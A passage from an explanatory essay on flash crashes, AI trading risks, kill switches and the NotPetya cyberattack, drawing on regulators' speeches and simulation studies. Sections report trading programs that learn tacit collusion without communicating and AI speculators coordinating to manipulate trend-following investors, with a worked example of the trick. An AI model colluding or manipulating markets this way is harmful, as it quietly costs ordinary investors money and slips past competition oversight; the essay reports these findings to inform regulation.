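The fund's rule about volume was the worst part of the design. High volume normally means that many people are willing to trade, so a seller can safely speed up. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The fund had once made a sale of similar size using methods that also took account of price and time. According to the joint report, the first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

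The five-second pause came from a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too far too fast. This one applied when a chain of stop orders, each triggering the next, would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could still add, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match buyers with sellers. It then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning, which set one price for all the orders that had built up. A buyer could therefore come back without being the first to bid in a falling market.

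The evidence that the pause ended the fall is mostly timing, but it is fairly persuasive. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery wasn't caused by the end of its selling.

### Who was to blame?

High-frequency traders were the obvious suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. Among the accounts that bought and sold constantly without building up large holdings, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash.

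The fast traders behaved normally during the crash. On ordinary days they tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and to sell as prices fell, and this statistical pattern did not change on 6 May, although the pattern for slower market makers did. The fast traders also never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, so the fast traders could not have absorbed the difference. Shortly before the pause they dumped about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell sharply again.

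An earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version is more careful about cause and effect, since prices and holdings influence each other. Its data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, which limits what it can show about who withdrew from the order book. The finding still matters for AI because it suggests that trading programs can worsen a crash without malfunctioning, by trading in a way that does little harm on a normal day.

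In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders you intend to cancel. Fortune (2016) reported that on the day of the crash he used an automated program to place about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before cancelling them. The CFTC found that this contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud.

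Sarao's plea established that he had cheated, but it did not show that his trades caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined detailed trading data and agreed with the original joint report. They blamed the state of the market that day together with the large sale, and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

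That wording seems about right. Prosecutors accused Sarao of using the same trick on many other days that did not end in a crash, and the fund sold $1.9 billion of contracts in 13 minutes. But fake sell orders could still have helped scare off buyers in a market already short of them.

Even the fund's role is disputed. The data company Nanex claimed that the fund always set a price and waited for buyers. A study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that the fund did this with half of its orders and sold the other half at whatever price was available.

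Investigators would probably have just as much trouble isolating AI's part in a future crash.

### The arithmetic of a sell-off

A simple formula shows why the same sale can be harmless one day and disastrous the next. Suppose somebody has to sell an amount S. Each unit sold lowers the price by a, and each unit the price falls makes other people sell a further amount b, for example because they have stop-loss orders or lenders demanding repayment.

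The first sale lowers the price by aS, which triggers new sales of abS. Those lower the price again and trigger sales of (ab)²S, and so on. As long as ab is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to a finite total:

total sales = S + abS + (ab)²S + … = S / (1 − ab)

If $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.1%, and each 1% fall triggers another $5 billion of sales, then ab is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. An initial sale of $1 billion leads to $2 billion of sales in total, and the price falls by 0.2%.

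Now suppose some of the buyers leave and the market loses less than half of its liquidity, so that $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.18% instead. Nobody is more anxious to sell, but ab is now 0.9. The same initial sale leads to $10 billion of sales in total, and the price falls by 1.8%, nine times as far as before.

When ab reaches 1, every round of selling sets off another of the same size, and the formula has no finite answer. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last. Real prices eventually stop falling for reasons outside the formula, such as when the forced sellers run out of things to sell, somebody decides the price is a bargain, or the exchange stops trading.

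The formula's main weakness is that it treats a and b as constants, although they change within seconds in a crash. On 6 May, the emptying order book increased a. The fund's program added a separate feedback loop driven by volume instead of price. A circuit breaker interrupts the process because prices can't trigger new sales while trading is stopped, and any offers to buy that arrive during the halt reduce a.

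### Faulty software, false news and thin trading

Several failures combined in the 2010 flash crash. Three later events had simpler causes, which makes it easier to see what each kind of failure does by itself.

**Knight Capital** was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, it installed new software for sending orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an expensive failure began with a small mistake, when a technician copied the software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched that code on. The old code was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer, but Knight had moved the function that kept count in 2005 and never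 retested the code.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders, turning 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but those emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old code as well. The Three Mile Island operators made the same sort of mistake when they cut back the emergency water.

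Knight lost over $460 million and became part of another company within a year. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and prices moved by more than 10%. But the stock market as a whole did not crash. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others, so much of the pressure on the overall market cancelled out, and other traders don't seem to have started dumping shares in response. In the formula's terms, S was huge but b was close to zero. A 2010 rule already required brokers to have controls to prevent this, but Knight's were inadequate.

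At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone who had hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. KQED reported that the main American share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false, and prices quickly recovered. Oil prices and government bond yields had also dipped as traders moved money into safer assets.

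Programs reacting to fake news were probably part of the cause of this fall, as people often say, since some do trade on headlines. But the only evidence in early reports was that some traders blamed automatic trading, according to Daily Maverick. A human who read the tweet would also have had good reason to sell. Either way, the market worked more or less as intended and the information was wrong. This is also a small example of a hack causing a market fall, so the two favourite candidates for an AI Chernobyl are not entirely separate.

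Of these events, the false tweet is the closest to Thomas's scenario of AI systems all misreading one headline. But the tweet was easy to correct because the Associated Press and the White House both knew the truth and people trusted them. An ambiguous headline could not be corrected as quickly.

Sterling fell nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds on 7 October 2016, just after midnight in London. Most of the fall reversed within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) uses data from a platform that handles 5 to 10% of trading in the two currencies. At 00:06 the platform held a healthy £60 million of orders near the current price. By 00:07:17 there were almost no orders to buy.

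Given how much people were selling, sterling should have fallen by between 1% and 3%, according to one model. Its 1.8% loss in the first 15 seconds fits that estimate, but the full fall was at least three times as large as estimated. The most likely reason is that the usual buyers had left the market.

Data from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, support this. Its *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) reports that dealers' trading in sterling derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate, dropped from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. The gap between buying and selling prices at investment banks was 60 times wider than normal. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders stepped in to buy, but not enough to stop the fall. Some fast traders stayed in the market when the banks left, so fast traders don't always make a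 crash worse.

The FCA also measured a feedback loop between the ordinary currency market and the derivatives market. Dealers set derivative prices by watching the ordinary market, and traders in the ordinary market use derivatives to limit their risk, so trouble in each market made the other worse. The FCA estimated that this loop made the ordinary market 12% less liquid. Putting a multiplier of 1.12 into the sales formula gives an ab of only about 0.11. The comparison is loose, because the FCA measured liquidity instead of forced sales, but it suggests that the loop explains little of the crash compared with the initial loss of buyers.

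Nobody has established exactly what started the fall in sterling. *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), from the BIS, the organisation that serves the world's central banks, lists several contributors. The fall happened during the quietest part of the trading day, some traders had to sell to cover bets they had made with options, and the falling price triggered stop-loss orders. Some of the staff on duty also knew less about which trading algorithms suited the conditions.

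A circuit breaker may have added to the problem. Trading in sterling futures paused automatically, and Noss and colleagues note that some market makers rely on futures prices to decide what to offer in the ordinary currency market. Without those prices, they may have withdrawn, though Noss and colleagues say it is hard to know how much this mattered. A pause that helps one market can apparently harm another that stays open, which is a good reason to coordinate pauses across linked markets.

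### Why prices came back

Companies were worth about the same at 3 p.m. on 6 May 2010 as half an hour earlier, and the British economy was about the same after midnight on 7 October 2016 as before. Once buyers had checked that nothing terrible had happened, they could easily profit by buying at prices that were far too low. They had the cash to do it and were confident that the exchange would honour the trade.

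Flash crashes recover partly by definition. *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) lists a return to roughly the original price as one of the key features of a flash event. A sudden fall that did not reverse would be called a crash instead. Because the record of flash crashes excludes such falls, it is bound to look reassuring and can't show how likely a similar sell-off is to become something worse.

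Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said the BIS report *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) had found no material losses at systemically important institutions and very little effect on other markets. A summary of the report says flash events have generally been short-lived and have had no immediate consequences for financial stability, but warns that they could undermine confidence.

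These episodes also show why a crash's peak loss is a bad measure of whether it counts as an AI Chernobyl. The 2010 crash was a sell-off of about $1 trillion, which is within Russell's range for an AI disaster, and the false tweet briefly took $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. The market recovered almost all of that money within the hour, whereas Knight never recovered its $460 million. The losses that remain a month later are a much better measure.

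A crash would do lasting damage if something stopped buyers from returning, or ruined people before the buyers came back. Borrowing is the most obvious way this could happen. An investor who buys $100 million of shares with $10 million of their own money and $90 million of debt loses everything if prices fall by 10%. Before that point, the lender usually makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the investor can't pay, the lender sells the shares. The sale raises b in the formula and makes the loss permanent, because the investor no longer owns the shares when the price recovers.

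In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell bonds to meet demands for collateral, which pushed bond prices down and led to more demands. The Bank of England had to step in as a buyer. Flash crashes have mostly been too short to start this cycle. Many lenders calculate what they are owed only once or a few times a day, so a price that recovers in ten minutes may never lead to a margin call. A fall that lasted until the end of the day would be much more dangerous than a deeper one that reversed within a few hours.

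This also affects Russell's scenario of coordinated trades that cause a worldwide recession. Whoever tried it would need a great deal to sell, and would lose money on every sale at a depressed price. Their own selling would probably not be enough, so they would have to find a market full of indebted investors and push prices down far enough that lenders forced those investors to sell too.

A crash could also break the system for completing trades. In many markets, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees that each will get what they agreed to. If a large trading firm fails, the clearing house covers its obligations from collateral and a shared fund. Knight's losses were small enough for the market to absorb. If several much bigger firms failed on the same day and the fund ran out, even healthy firms couldn't be sure of being paid, and many would stop trading.

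The worst case is probably a loss of trust in the trading records. In 2010 the exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades made at absurd prices because they had reliable records of who had sold what, when and at what price. If an attacker had altered those records, or convinced people that they had been altered, the exchanges would not have known which trades to cancel. A circuit breaker could halt trading, but nobody would know when it was safe to resume.

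## Would AI traders make crashes more likely or worse?

The flash crashes of the 2010s happened without modern AI. The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts on 6 May 2010 followed a rule that fits in one sentence. AI traders could still make such a crash worse by selling at the same moment, by selling more as prices fall, or by leaving the market, which would make each sale move prices further. Central bankers have warned about this since at least 2024. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, though, and a detailed one from October 2026 suggests that the popular worry, that many copies of one model will misread the news, is only part of the problem.

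### How much trading does AI do?

Computer models already drive a large share of trading in shares, currencies and some government bonds, as Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial surveillance, told central bankers in the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026). But these models work in very different ways.

Older trading algorithms mostly follow fixed rules. A person chose the rule behind the 2010 program, and anyone who read the code could see why it sped up. A reinforcement learning trader learns its own rule by making trades, usually in a simulated market at first, and gradually doing more of whatever earned a profit. Its designers choose the goal but not the method, so they may not know how it will behave in a crash. An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a company's results, judge what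 they mean for the share price and place an order. It needs no special training in trading, and thousands of firms can rent the same model.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In July, Adrian wrote in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) that machine learning was producing signals for fast traders and generative AI was reading earnings calls and news in real time. Adrian called the impact so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive", although large banks and hedge funds were adopting the technology faster.

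Surveys can make AI trading look more advanced than it is. A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*. That figure covers finance firms in general, so it presumably includes banks that use agents to sort customer complaints as well as hedge funds that let them trade. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolio. The survey came from Investing.com, whose visitors are probably more interested in trading tools than the average person with a pension. Investors who ask a chatbot about a share also don't necessarily let it sell for them. Kohli notes that data on trades by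 AI agents don't yet exist at scale, so nobody knows how much of the market these agents control.

### Many agents, few opinions

Herding, in which many traders make the same trade at the same time, is older than AI. In October 1987, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares using portfolio insurance, a formula for selling as prices fell. On the 19th, American shares lost about a fifth of their value. AI could add a model monoculture, in which many firms depend on the same few models, so that their errors and reactions coincide.

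Some algebra shows how much agreement matters. Suppose N agents each place an order, with purchases counting as positive and sales as negative. Each agent's orders have the same variance, σ². The correlation between any two agents is r, which is 0 if they trade independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. The variance of the total is then Nσ² from the individual agents, plus rσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ways of pairing one agent with another. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order. As a share of one agent's variance, it is

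1/N + (1 − 1/N)r

For 1,000 independent agents, this comes to 0.001. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the average order varies only about 3% as much as a single agent's, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If r is 0.3 instead, the standard deviation is about 55% of one agent's. Two agents with that correlation still take opposite sides about 40% of the time (if their orders follow a bell curve), but the group pushes prices about 17 times as hard as independent agents would. With a million agents, the standard deviation falls to 0.1% of one agent's if they are independent, but stays at 55% if r is 0.3.

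Kohli uses this formula to estimate how many independent investors a crowd of AI advisers is equivalent to. The answer is about two, however many customers the advisers have. The estimate has three inputs:

- One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026.
- Rival models share about half of the variation in their views. Kohli takes this from a trading simulation by Ross and colleagues at MIT, who also found that models agree more as they become more capable.
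- The customer's own circumstances account for 40% of the variation in the advice, which is Kohli's assumption.

Even an unlimited number of equally popular AI companies would raise the answer only to 3.5, because their models would still behave similarly. The assumption about customers matters more. If customers' circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation, the formula would give about six.

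Correlated trading is dangerous when traders share a mistake or sell too fast for buyers to keep up. It can also be justified. If a company turns out to be bankrupt, everybody should want to sell its shares.

Some crowding may already be visible. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes research on a strategy of trading on the news. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, peaked near 4.5 but drifted down to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018, as language models that could process news became widely available. The researchers blamed crowding. But the ratio would also fall if AI made prices reflect the news faster, which is what a market is supposed to do. The decline also doesn't show how those traders would behave in a panic.

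Regulators could accidentally make a monoculture worse. Adrian warned that if supervisors implicitly favour a small set of approved AI providers, more firms will depend on the same systems and fail together.

### What happened in a simulated market

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulated stock market to test when AI advisers would make prices fall further. The market contains 20 large American companies, with underlying returns based on real daily data from 1990 to 2022, and a few thousand customers. Some customers talk to their AI adviser each day, and more do so after a big price move. The adviser then shifts their money towards the shares it favours. Half the accounts also have an automatic rule that cuts their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. Trades made by the advisers and by these rules all move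 prices.

Kohli then measured how far the agents themselves pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was about 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%.

Replacing the dominant AI company with ten equal ones made no measurable difference. An adviser that rates one share poorly usually buys another, so when advisers agree, money mostly moves between companies. The whole market fell when the automatic risk rules reacted to the same volatility and sold everything at once, which is closer to the 1987 crash than to a crash caused by a misread headline.

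The remedies that worked changed the rules and the timing of sales, not the models:

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI companies instead of one dominant one | No measurable effect |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | No effect, or up to 12% larger |
| Sales spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on AI trading once it passes 20% of normal volume | 35% smaller |
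| Different risk-rule settings for different accounts | 52% smaller |
| The cap, slower sales and varied settings together | 63% smaller |

Kohli concludes that model concentration drives crowding in individual shares, not market-wide selling. The evidence that it drives crowding is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't drive market-wide selling. Switching to ten equal AI companies reduced the measure of crowding by 1%, or by 5% when the agents made bolder bets, and neither reduction is clearly different from zero. Tailoring the advice more closely to each customer reduced the measure by 10% to 15%.

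Concentration mattered far more when one company's model was wrong. Kohli made some agents too pessimistic for five days, as a misread headline or a poisoned data source might. An error in the dominant company's model lowered prices by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for an error at one of ten equal companies. When every model made the same error, prices fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of companies. That case is the closest in the simulation to Thomas's scenario of AI systems all misreading the news, and the fall was only slightly larger than the one after the false 2013 tweet about the White House.

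The AI advisers did the most damage in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market, the 2020 crash, in which these shares fell by about 40%, became 8.6 percentage points deeper. The low point of the 2008 crisis became slightly shallower, because the advisers sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom. Ordinary volatility hardly changed in any of the simulations, at 19.5% a year without the advisers and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A long calm period would therefore be poor evidence that AI advisers were safe.

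These results depend heavily on how Kohli set up the market. The agents are formulas, not language models. Kohli chose how many accounts have automatic risk rules, and those rules produce most of the selling. Other investors appear only as an equation for how prices respond to trades, so the model leaves out people who buy because they think shares have become cheap. Such buyers ended the crashes of 2010 and 2016.

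The simulation also runs in one-day steps, so it can produce the longer falls that lead to margin calls but not a flash crash. In one variation, Kohli made buyers retreat more sharply under stress, and one of the three simulated markets collapsed completely. Real crashes have also been worst when buyers left, which makes the direction of this result more believable than its size.

### Do language models herd less than people?

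Some experiments suggest that AI could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding, in which participants take turns trading an asset. Each participant gets a private hint about the asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. They may be tempted to ignore the hint and follow the crowd.

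The language models relied on their private hints more than human participants had, and made more rational decisions overall. Hansen and Lee thought that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles. But the models did follow the crowd when their instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit and herding was the best strategy. A real trading firm would probably give its agent such instructions.

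This is compatible with the worry about monoculture, because traders can make the same trade for two reasons. They may copy each other, which the experiment tests, or they may reason in the same way from the same information. The experiment doesn't test the second reason, because it gives each participant a different hint. A thousand agents that read the same headline could all sell even if each followed its own judgement.

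Language models may also make price swings bigger by forecasting that recent trends will continue. According to Kohli's summary of a 2024 study by Shuaiyu Chen and colleagues, the models' forecasts of share returns extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. An agent that forecasts further falls in a share will sell while its price is dropping, even if it ignores other traders. But when Kohli tripled this tendency in the simulation, the worst falls didn't get any worse.

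In a 2026 mathematical paper that Kohli cites, Nagaraj and Lee argue that investors can't diversify away the risk from shared AI models, so regulators have to prevent it in advance. Kohli's simulation results partly conflict with this argument, since varying the risk rules reduced market-wide selling even when the models stayed the same.

### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs might also learn to work together against other investors. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this by simulating a market in which a few speculators know something about an asset's true value, other traders buy and sell more or less at random, and a market maker sets the price. If the speculators compete, each trades heavily on what it knows, and the price soon reflects that information. If they all hold back, the information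 stays valuable for longer and they make more money in total.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji had each speculator use Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning method. The program keeps a running estimate of how much profit each possible order earns in each situation, and increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimate. Although the programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in a competitive market.

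The programs reached this outcome in two ways. In markets without much random trading, they learned something like a threat. Each program held back as long as the price suggested that the others were doing the same, and traded aggressively for a while if it didn't. This requires a price clear enough to reveal whether any program has stopped holding back. The researchers called the other route "artificial stupidity". A program that lost money on a few aggressive trades, perhaps through bad luck, stopped trying them and never learned that they would usually be profitable. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all became too cautious. This route worked even in markets with a lot of random trading.

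The second route is more worrying for regulators because competition law usually looks for an agreement, and here there is no agreement, threat or signal to find. But the programs learned over a very large number of rounds in a market whose basic rules stayed the same. Real markets change, and a new competitor could profit by trading aggressively while everyone else held back.

Collusion like this would not cause a crash by itself, but it would make prices less informative and markets less liquid, so a later wave of selling would move prices further. Ordinary investors would lose money slowly and in ways that are hard to see, which makes collusion a poor candidate for an AI Chernobyl even if the total losses became large.

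### Exploiting slower investors

AI traders could also pose a more direct threat by causing price swings on purpose. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes Wharton research that found well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. These investors include trend followers and anyone with a stop-loss order.

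The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann described a human version of the trick in 1990. Suppose some speculators know that a share is worth $100 and buy enough to push the price to $103. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $110, and the speculators sell to them. The price then drops and may fall well below $100 as the trend followers sell. Speculators can also do the reverse, selling first to set off stop-loss orders and then buying the shares back at a lower price.

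Planning matters here because the opening trade makes no sense by itself. The speculators pay $103 for something they know is worth $100 only because of what they expect other people to do next. Coordination matters too, because a rival who also knew the true value would sell at $103 and stop the rise before the trend followers arrived. The trick therefore fails if well-informed traders with enough money stay outside the group.

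The AI advisers in Kohli's simulation would be good targets for such speculators. Their risk rules make them sell predictably when volatility rises, so a faster trader could cause some volatility, sell ahead of them and buy afterwards. Kohli lists this front-running among the things the simulation leaves out, and notes that other traders might equally dampen the sell-off by buying. Predictable selling would also make the deliberate market-crashing trades in Russell's scenario somewhat cheaper, because the attacker would only have to sell enough to start everybody else selling.

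### What central bankers can see so far

Officials began worrying about AI trading before there was much of it to observe. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risks in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). He warned that AI traders might collude undetected or make markets more volatile, and that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep? Bank of England warns against AI trading strategies*. In July 2025, economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, thought small investors' use of AI could fuel herding and liquidity crises, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* (2025).

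Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, and that the job was to monitor whether use was growing as expected and whether anyone had missed a risk, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In a November 2026 speech, listed by the Bank of England (2026) as "Principals and Agents", Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Hall may not have changed his mind, since the first statement was about risk at the time and the second was about what trading agents could do.

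In its November assessment, the Bank's full committee also discussed the danger that could arise when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, as Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has made much the same case. In February 2025 he said that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation, which could feed bubbles and crashes, according to InvestmentNews. In a November 2026 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), he also raised the concern that traders might rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

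A few days earlier, the Federal Reserve had published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. They mostly pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint, so the survey isn't strong support for Barr's warning about trading. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), Barr added herding and market manipulation by self-learning algorithms to these risks.

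Officials say the effects they can already observe are much more limited. Adrian cites IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds rebalance their portfolios much faster than traditional funds, which could amplify price swings if many funds respond to similar signals. He also forecasts that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors and more from AI systems reacting in parallel. The agreement among officials is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same research and go to the same meetings. Breeden and Adrian, for example, gave their June speeches at the same forum on the same day.

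The Bank of England is trying to produce better evidence. In a letter published in April, Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. She said the Bank was working with other countries to test whether AI agents would herd and amplify a sell-off, as Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By June it was working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the BIS on simulations that show which features of an agent's design cause herding. Some of these tests use agents built on real language models rather than formulas like Kohli's.

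### Would a kill switch work?

Breeden suggested that these simulations could also examine market-wide kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Individual firms already have something similar. European rules, for example, require a firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel all its orders at once. Such a switch could have saved Knight Capital a lot of money in 2012, but it helps much less when every firm's system is working as designed and the trouble comes from them all selling together.

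A market-wide switch could stop all trading or only trading by AI systems. Stopping all trading would work much like the circuit breaker American exchanges already have, which first halts the whole stock market after a 7% fall. The main difference would be that officials could act before prices fell that far, if they recognised the problem in time.

To stop only AI trading, exchanges would have to know which orders came from AI, and those orders look the same as any others. Firms could label them, but the labels would miss a customer who asks a chatbot what to do and then presses "sell". If AI systems were also doing much of the buying, stopping them would remove buyers during a crash, when they were needed. In the 2016 sterling crash, stopping all automated trading would have removed the high-frequency traders who were still buying.

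Kill switches also work best on exchanges, where one operator can refuse all orders. Adrian said they may be less effective in private markets and in over-the-counter markets, where firms trade directly with each other. He expects AI to bring faster, more automated trading to these less liquid markets. An exchange can block a rogue agent without its cooperation, but it can't stop the agent from trading elsewhere.

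Circuit breakers can also encourage traders to sell sooner, for fear of being stuck when trading halts, as Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical paper in 1994. An AI trader that had learned the threshold for a halt might do the same, and faster. A halt also doesn't cancel debts, so investors who had to sell to repay a lender would still have to sell when trading resumed.

In a 2024 article republished by interest.co.nz, the IMF recommended that authorities decide whether to redesign circuit breakers and margin requirements for AI-driven flash crashes. Kohli's cap on AI trading is one possible design. It slows the agents instead of shutting them off, and it requires only the total of their trades, which firms could report without revealing any customer's account. Used alone, the cap interfered with trading on about 15% of days, which real investors would probably not tolerate. When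 the agents also had varied risk rules and spread out their sales, it took effect on only 0.7% of days.

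## How does a cyberattack or software fault spread between organisations?

A vast cyberattack, the other leading candidate for an AI Chernobyl, would also have to spread beyond its first victim. Even without modern AI, harm has already spread between organisations through malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, through software that many of them get from the same supplier, and through the loss of a service that they relied on the victim to provide.

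### Software that copies itself

On 27 June 2017, hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukrainian organisations. The hackers were Russian military intelligence officers, according to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). NotPetya looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to restore them. But paying could not restore the files, because the attackers had kept no means of undoing the damage.

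The attackers first broke into the company behind a tax program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used, and sent NotPetya out through the program. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how it spread through Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which had the tax program on one computer in Odessa. Maersk's worldwide network had few internal barriers, so within minutes machines were failing in offices and ports around the world. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the whole network, and 17 of the company's 76 port terminals stopped working. Ships at sea kept sailing normally, but cranes could not unload them and customers could not book new shipments. The largest cargo terminal in the Port of Los Angeles stayed shut until 1 July, according to *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

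Maersk's IT managers had already warned about the lack of barriers. They had planned and budgeted for a network redesign, but it never happened, partly because it did not count towards their bonuses.

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but no separate backup of its domain controllers, about 150 machines that stored a map of the network and controlled which users could access which systems. If one failed, it was supposed to be restored from the others, but NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, where the office happened to be offline because of a power cut. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee took it to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

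Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job its chairman said would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive. Full recovery took nearly two months. The company estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million, although some staff reportedly thought that was too low.

Estimates of NotPetya's reach differ. Maersk's chief executive spoke of about 7,000 companies worldwide. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that it infected most companies operating in Ukraine, which would be far more, since about a million businesses there used the tax program. It also infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state energy companies, so the attackers evidently could not control where it spread. A White House assessment put the total damage at $10 billion, which made it the costliest cyberattack until then, though the total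 was far below Russell's range for an AI disaster.

### When does an outbreak die out?

Whether self-copying software takes off depends on its reproduction number, R, a measure that epidemiologists also use for diseases. R is the average number of other machines that each infected machine goes on to infect:

R = contacts per infected machine × chance that a contact succeeds × share of machines still vulnerable

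Suppose each infected machine contacts ten others before somebody disconnects it, a contact with a vulnerable machine succeeds a quarter of the time, and 80% of machines are vulnerable. Each infected machine then infects an average of 10 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 2 others, so R is 2. The first machine infects two more, those two infect four, and those four infect eight. After ten rounds, 2,047 machines have been infected, including the first.

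Now suppose that patching (installing the fix for a known flaw) cuts the vulnerable share to 32%. R falls to 0.8, so each round of infections is smaller than the last, and one infected machine leads on average to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 infected machines, including itself. This is the same sum as for a sell-off, with R in place of ab. The outbreak shrinks as long as fewer than 40% of machines are vulnerable, so a network can be fairly safe from this kind of spread even if many of its users never install the fix.

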